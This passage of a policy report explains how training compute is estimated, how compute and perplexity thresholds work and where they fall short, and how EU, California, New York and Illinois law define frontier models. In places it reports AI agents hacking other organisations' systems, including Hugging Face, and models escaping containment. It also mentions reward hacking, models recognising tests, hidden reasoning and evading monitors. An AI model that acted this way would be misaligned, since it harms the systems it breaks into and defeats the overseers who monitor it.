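where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from the work that each token causes for each parameter. To make a prediction, the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. To learn from its error, it then does two similar calculations in reverse. One finds how the parameter should change, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer. Each takes another multiplication and addition, so the total is six.

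Meta trained two of its Llama 3 models on similar amounts of text:

- 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The smaller model is below the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the larger one is at nearly four times that threshold. The formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing tokens with one another in long documents, but this rarely matters when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

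For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, N should be the number of parameters each token uses, which is about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

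People can also estimate compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or up to 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Multiplying the weekly figure by the number of chips gives the maximum for a week-long training run. Real runs achieve less, often under half, because chips spend time waiting for data.

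Meta's figures on chip use provide a check on the formula. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model, on chips with a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and said it had used 38 to 43 per cent of that peak. That gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10 to 25 per cent more than the formula gives. A cloud company could check a developer's declared figure the same way without seeing the model, because it knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long.

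### Compute as a first filter

Compute became a regulatory measure because it used to predict a model's ability well. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's average prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as training compute grows. When developers used compute optimally, a tenfold increase cut the loss by about 11 per cent. Lower loss usually came with better performance on useful tasks. The compute used in large training runs also grew about fourfold each year from 2010, so the newest and largest models tended to be the most capable.

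According to Heim and Koessler, training compute has practical advantages as a measure: developers can estimate it before training starts, it is easy to calculate, and it is hard to cut without making the model worse, at least with a given design and training method. Compute also costs money, so a threshold mostly exempts small developers.

They propose compute as a first filter for choosing which models a regulator should examine, not as a measure of risk. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, provided it could lift them if they proved unnecessary. In their view, most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

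In a separate paper from 2024, Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered what should happen after the filter. Ideally, a company would estimate how likely a model is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and compare the result with a preset limit. They thought such estimates too unreliable to decide individual cases, so they recommended using them to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on those thresholds. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, agree that the estimates are weak and warn that, for rare catastrophes, the calculation may give a very broad range and no clear limit.

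Defenders of compute thresholds therefore largely accept the Institute for Law & AI's objection that compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. This objection is a strong argument against using compute to decide that a model is safe. For example, the 7-billion-parameter models that ranked CVs unfairly would fall far below any current threshold, and hiring laws have to cover them. The objection is weaker against using compute as a filter, which can wrongly flag many harmless models as long as follow-up tests clear them. But a filter also has to catch the dangerous models, and compute thresholds have become worse at that.

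### Better algorithms and the models below the line

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support a fixed threshold. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023 that much smaller models outperformed within a year. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. It gives about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth as much, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one of the models Hooker listed as outperforming Falcon.

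Developers call such savings compute multipliers. In a video for investors, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that a multiplier of 4 lets the company train the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers accumulate, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026). If a developer found multipliers of 4 and 3 that combined fully, a model that used to need 10²⁶ FLOP would need a twelfth of that, about 8.3 × 10²⁴. It would then fall below both of the main legal thresholds without losing any ability.

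Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited role they gave thresholds. They expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, giving regulators time to adjust the thresholds. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate it falls tenfold in about two years and three months, which is slow enough that a legislature could just about keep up.

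The evidence from 2026 supports Hooker on this point. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some far less, and much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. In early 2025, Anthropic had already told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quoted.

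California's AI safety law did not cover an OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blamed this gap on sole reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, although it expects the change to capture more of its own models than of most competitors'.

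A lower threshold would catch more of the efficient new models, but also old ones that nobody now considers advanced, such as the original GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3. Heim and Koessler point out that regulators may also want to raise a threshold if they learn that models of a certain size pose little danger, or if cheaper computing has brought many small firms under the rules.

One could instead count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms by multiplying the actual compute by the efficiency gained since some reference date. Under that measure, the model in the example above would still count as 10²⁶. But outsiders would have to know the multiplier, and Anthropic's chart of its own multipliers has no numbers on the vertical axis. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,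 saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A regulator with the legal power to demand the figures would still need experts able to check them.

### Ability that a pre-training count misses

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because the research linking compute to ability concerned pre-training and because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total, or 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. Developers and customers also fine-tune the same model many times, so a total that included fine-tuning would need repeated recalculation. However, they also cite estimates that changes after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Even a complete count of operations would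 include only the small amount of compute these changes add, so it would not reflect how much they improve the model.

**Reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours to train R1 to reason, roughly 5 per cent of what it had already used to train the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3. This small addition produced one of the best reasoning models of early 2025. Other developers have since used much more compute at this stage. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

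Regulators can answer part of this objection by counting all the training, as a recital to the EU's AI Act suggests. That would include Grok 4's second stage, but it would only double the total. The larger problem is that an operation used for reinforcement learning does not add the same ability as one used for pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index has grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

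Running a trained model, called inference, takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, less than a billionth of the compute in a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. The extra reasoning may be enough for the model to solve a problem it would otherwise fail. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that if companies kept shifting resources from training to inference, governance based on training compute thresholds could stop working.

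Ord also noted an effect in the other direction. If the dangerous ability appears only when a model thinks for a long time, each use is expensive, and someone who steals the weights needs a great deal of hardware to run many copies. That offers some protection against large-scale misuse but little against a single successful attack, since a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy needed only $168 of computing.

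Distillation can transfer ability from a stronger teacher model to a small student model while the student's own training compute stays low. Suppose a developer trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which were generated by a teacher with 400 billion active parameters. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating the teacher's text adds 2 × (400 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is only 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

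ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. The advantage of following closely comes partly from distillation, but also from published methods and leaked ideas, none of which appear in the Chinese developers' compute figures.

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examined these gaps as legal loopholes in 2025. Besides fine-tuning and extra inference, they discussed using an existing model to train a new one, and model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. A company could use any of these methods to stay under a threshold, but it might equally use them just to save money. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to close the loopholes and keep the thresholds. For example, rules can count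 a parent model's compute towards the total for models derived from it when the same company made both. This is much harder when the parent model belongs to a competitor that won't disclose how much compute it used.

The best way to address all three gaps is to add a second test. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations, to identify the strongest models, or with the number of users, to identify the most widely used. Both measures are available later than a compute estimate, so a developer would learn only after training that an unexpectedly capable model falls under the rules, but that is better than never finding out.

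### How many models are above the thresholds?

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By about June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above that level. Its researchers reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware, such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance. To find candidates from lesser-known developers, they looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to have reached the threshold. But a high score may reflect either a lot of compute or very efficient use of a little.

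The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast the same year that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

The old trend predicted the size of the largest runs fairly well, at least until early 2025. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourfold growth each year from there gives about 3 × 10²⁶ by the time of Grok 3, which Epoch puts at between 4 and 5 × 10²⁶. Forecasts of the number of models seem less reliable, because they assume that other leading developers will follow with runs of similar size. Most 2026 models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers, fell short of 10²⁶. Epoch's forecast of 30 models may therefore prove too high, though nobody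 can check it properly while most companies keep their training compute secret.

A lack of hardware does not explain the low numbers. In December 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could already do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, as Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. At that rate, the site could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under a week. Lee expected another Microsoft site to be able to do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

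Tying the threshold to the largest training run can keep the number of covered models from growing. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* similarly calls a model "frontier" if it is among the top ten by training compute when it is released. Such rules keep the list short, but they can miss capable models that were trained with less compute. By Epoch's definition, a Claude model could lead the capability tests and still not be a frontier model if ten weaker models had used more compute.

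### Perplexity as an alternative

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers measure the result of pre-training instead of the compute that goes into it. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it has not seen before. If the text has *n* tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

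and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss that developers reduce during pre-training.

Suppose a model predicts four tokens and assigns the correct ones probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −3.32, so the log-perplexity is 0.83 (3.32 divided by 4) and the perplexity is about 2.3. On average, the model's uncertainty is the same as in a choice between 2.3 equally likely tokens. If a better model assigns the third token a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the log-perplexity falls to 0.66 and the perplexity to 1.9.

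OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The test text is a snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but cannot say which. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

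Perplexity avoids the main weakness of compute as a measure. If a better algorithm produces a stronger base model with a tenth of the operations, the compute count falls but perplexity still shows the improvement. This holds whether people or AI systems invented the algorithm, which matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could bring a rush of pre-training advances as early as 2027. Developers can also predict loss from smaller training runs. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

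Comparing models from different companies is harder, partly because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 40-byte line of code equally well overall, but one splits it into ten tokens and the other into eight. If the first has an average error of 0.8 per token, the second has an average of 1.0 and looks worse. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test text and the same tokens when it reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the score for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggesting that other developers report the error per byte of text. That would give both models in the example the same score. Developers would still need a shared test text that none of their models had trained on.

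Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Anyone who judged by perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, including reasoning models.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection when he replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared the losses of older models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

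| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

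Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure once a limit depended on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, where a developer could build a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, or disagree with the company about whether a change to the training method was a trick.

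Kaplan's remaining objection is that if companies agreed to limit only pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He notes that Anthropic's larger recent models did better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, with scores ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). This is weak support for relying on larger base models because, as he acknowledges, models have also become better at recognising tests. He also concedes that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which is one of the reasons Pachocki wants a limit.

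Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still support a perplexity limit as a first step. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better algorithms that their companies could not yet use, and that progress could jump if a company broke the agreement or someone stole the methods. They would therefore also limit research on pre-training algorithms.

Kaplan prefers to combine capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also thinks developers should wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. His measures would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but most require a finished model or access to a company's private records. A regulator with neither can still ask how many chips a developer plans to use and for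 how long.

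## How do EU and US laws draw the line?

EU law sorts general-purpose AI models into two tiers, and the upper tier is close to what researchers call frontier models. A model belongs in the upper tier if it is as capable as the most advanced models, and the law presumes this once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Laws in California, New York and Illinois use the term "frontier model" and set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, with no test of capability. A model can therefore face the EU's strictest rules for AI models without counting as a frontier model in any of the three states. Congress has passed no general law on the subject, and current federal policy relies on a classified test of hacking ability.

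### General-purpose AI models in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly what researchers call foundation models. The Act's definition covers models that show "significant generality", can do many different tasks well and can be built into many other products. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The EU's definition depends mainly on what a model can do, whereas Bommasani and colleagues defined foundation models by their broad training data and adaptability.

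A small developer would struggle to apply that wording, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, added an easier indicator in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission expects a model to be general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. It chose this figure because a recital to the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. By the usual formula, a billion-parameter model needs about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP, so many models of that size fall short.

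The indicator can wrongly include or exclude a model, in which case the model's actual range of abilities decides whether it is general-purpose. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the indicator but is too narrow to be general-purpose. A model that only generates songs is also too narrow, and Anderljung's group had likewise seen a narrow range of uses for such a model. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather don't meet the indicator and are also too narrow. An unusually versatile model qualifies even if its training took less than 10²³ FLOP.

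GPT-3, whose training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would qualify. BERT used far less computation and was not built to write text, so it would not qualify. However, it was a leading example when researchers coined the term "foundation model", so the legal category is somewhat narrower in practice than the research term.

The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that ignores them risks enforcement action.

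### Models with systemic risk

The upper tier is general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments use almost the same comparison. The Commission confirms that the standard is not a fixed level of ability, so it rises as the best models improve.

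A developer cannot rank a model that it has not yet trained. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines set out how this works:

1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates how much compute it will use in total.
2. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and the method behind it. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep counting, because later training can push the model over the line.
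3. The developer may argue in its notification that the model will not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or forecasts. The burden of proof is on the developer.
4. The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, they end when the developer hears of the decision.

A developer cannot avoid the upper tier by promising good safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with strong safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control, so safeguards count only towards meeting the tier's duties. If the Act tested the finished product instead, a jailbreak could remove a model's safeguards after it had passed.

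The Commission can also designate a model for the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, the size of the model and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

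Designation lets the EU cover efficient models that a compute threshold misses. A company that trained a leading model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not automatically have to notify anyone, but the Commission could still designate the model. Officials would first have to notice the model and build a case, whereas the presumption puts that work on the developer.

The rules are less clear about how a model leaves the tier as it ages. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The guidelines describe no similar route for a model that entered the tier because of its compute. The test of whether such a model is among the most advanced applies at the time of notification, which does not help a developer whose model has since fallen behind.

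### What developers in each tier must do

The duties in the lower tier are mainly about information. Developers in the upper tier have the same duties and must also manage the risks that their models create. The European Commission lists them in its questions and answers on the guidelines:

| | All general-purpose AI models | Additional duties for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body | Notify the Commission of the model |
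| Other companies | Give businesses that build on the model information about its abilities and limits | None |
| The public | Publish a summary of the training content | None |
| Copyright | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | None |
| Testing | None | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses |
| Risk | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life |
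| Incidents | None | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
| Security | None | Protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack |
| Open-source models | Exempt from documentation but not from the copyright policy or the training summary | No exemption |

Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies.

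That exemption is narrower than the everyday use of "open source" suggests. The developer has to publish the model's parameters and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires very large companies to seek extra permission. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek such permission, so Llama 3 is open-weight but not open-source under the Commission's reading.

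For models in the upper tier, the Commission counts everything from the start of the main pre-training run as one life cycle, so a developer cannot avoid reassessing a model by calling an update a new version or treating reinforcement learning as a separate project. The life-cycle rule also matters for incidents during testing, such as those OpenAI disclosed in 2026. The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses purely for research before launch, but if the company later sells the model, the duty to manage risk reaches back to the start of training. It is unclear how these two rules apply together to a model that never reaches the market.

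### When someone else modifies a model

Many companies fine-tune models they did not make. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is a modification that used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Few modifications come near that figure, and even DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 fell far short of it. The Commission admits that few companies may meet the criterion now and calls it "primarily forward-looking". A company that does meet it has to document only its own changes. But if the original model was in the upper tier, the Commission presumes the new one is too, and the company takes on all the duties for systemic risk.

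If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other models. This can make the cutoff oddly low for large models. Someone who modifies a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP becomes a provider after using about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but may become one after using a twentieth of that if the original developer keeps its compute secret.

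The one-third rule works poorly for Heron, the imaginary open-weight model that someone fine-tuned on virology data. Heron took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so that person would have to use more than 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to meet the indicator, but a dangerous specialisation could take a tiny fraction of that. Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, the Commission could still argue that the change significantly altered the model's systemic risk. Otherwise, responsibility presumably stays with Heron's original developer.

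### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

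The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The requests followed the division between the tiers. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

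These requests are an early step. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office prefers to settle problems through technical discussions and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough. Businesses that build on a model can also complain to the office about the model's developer, which could give the office evidence it would not find itself.

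The Commission took a harder tone after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. By late November, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The panel of scientists, whose members the EU appointed in June, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. These requests show that the Commission's concern extends to incidents during a company's own testing.

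The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that does not require reopening the AI Act itself. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that officials would soon brief EU governments on plans to do this. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

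The threshold was still in place in September. In an interview published by 聯合新聞網 as *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel expected hundreds of models to exceed it within a few years and questioned how the AI Office would supervise them all. The number of models is a real problem, but raising the threshold would make it easier for efficient models to stay below it. The Commission could instead keep the low threshold and accept more rebuttals for models plainly behind the leaders, though this would mean more paperwork for everyone.

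The Digital Omnibus, the EU's package of amendments from July 2026, did not change the timetable for general-purpose AI models. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the rules for many high-risk uses, including AI in recruitment, education and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Critics who feared that frontier risks would take precedence over present harms can point to this delay. For at least sixteen more months, the EU can demand safety tests of the most advanced models but cannot enforce the postponed rules against the maker of a biased CV-screening tool, although existing laws against discrimination still apply.

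### California's frontier models

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 but did not become law. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut it down completely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that the bill required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

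Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its requirements for developers are much lighter, but it relies on the same 10²⁶ figure. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need additional laws.

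The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes by the developer. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

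On a natural reading of SB 53, a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's giant open-weight model is not a "frontier developer", because the law defines that term as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The EU's one-third rule is a different test but usually gives the same result.

SB 53 then separates developers by income. All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They also may not punish employees who raise certain safety concerns. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, has further duties:

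- It must publish a safety framework and follow it.
- It must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and say how far outsiders took part in them.
- It must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

The law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report an incident, but the state could not fine it under that provision for failing to.

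SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The law requires both the harm and the conduct, though some summaries list them as alternatives.

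This affects what developers must report. Even with a lower compute threshold, SB 53 might not have covered the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, because breaking into a company and stealing data may not count as a critical safety incident. Apart from deception, an event counts only if it causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk leads to harm. Deceiving the developer counts without any injury, but only if the model does it to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

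California has a procedure for updating its definitions, but it is slower than the EU's. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Only the legislature can make the change, although an earlier draft would have let the attorney general do it by regulation.

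### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on compute, and would have banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Mondaq, which publishes briefings by law firms, the final version from March 2026 adopts California's compute and revenue thresholds. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

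New York's amended law is still stricter than California's in some ways. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will supervise developers and can write further reporting rules without new legislation. Large developers must also tell the office who owns 5 per cent or more of the company.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same two thresholds, and Mondaq reports that it is the first US law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the company must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report.

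| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amendment March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
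| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Yearly for large developers |

California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait for its investigation to finish. SB 1047 had included both the 72-hour deadline and the yearly audit. California dropped them to get SB 53 passed, but two years after the veto of SB 1047, other states had put them into law.

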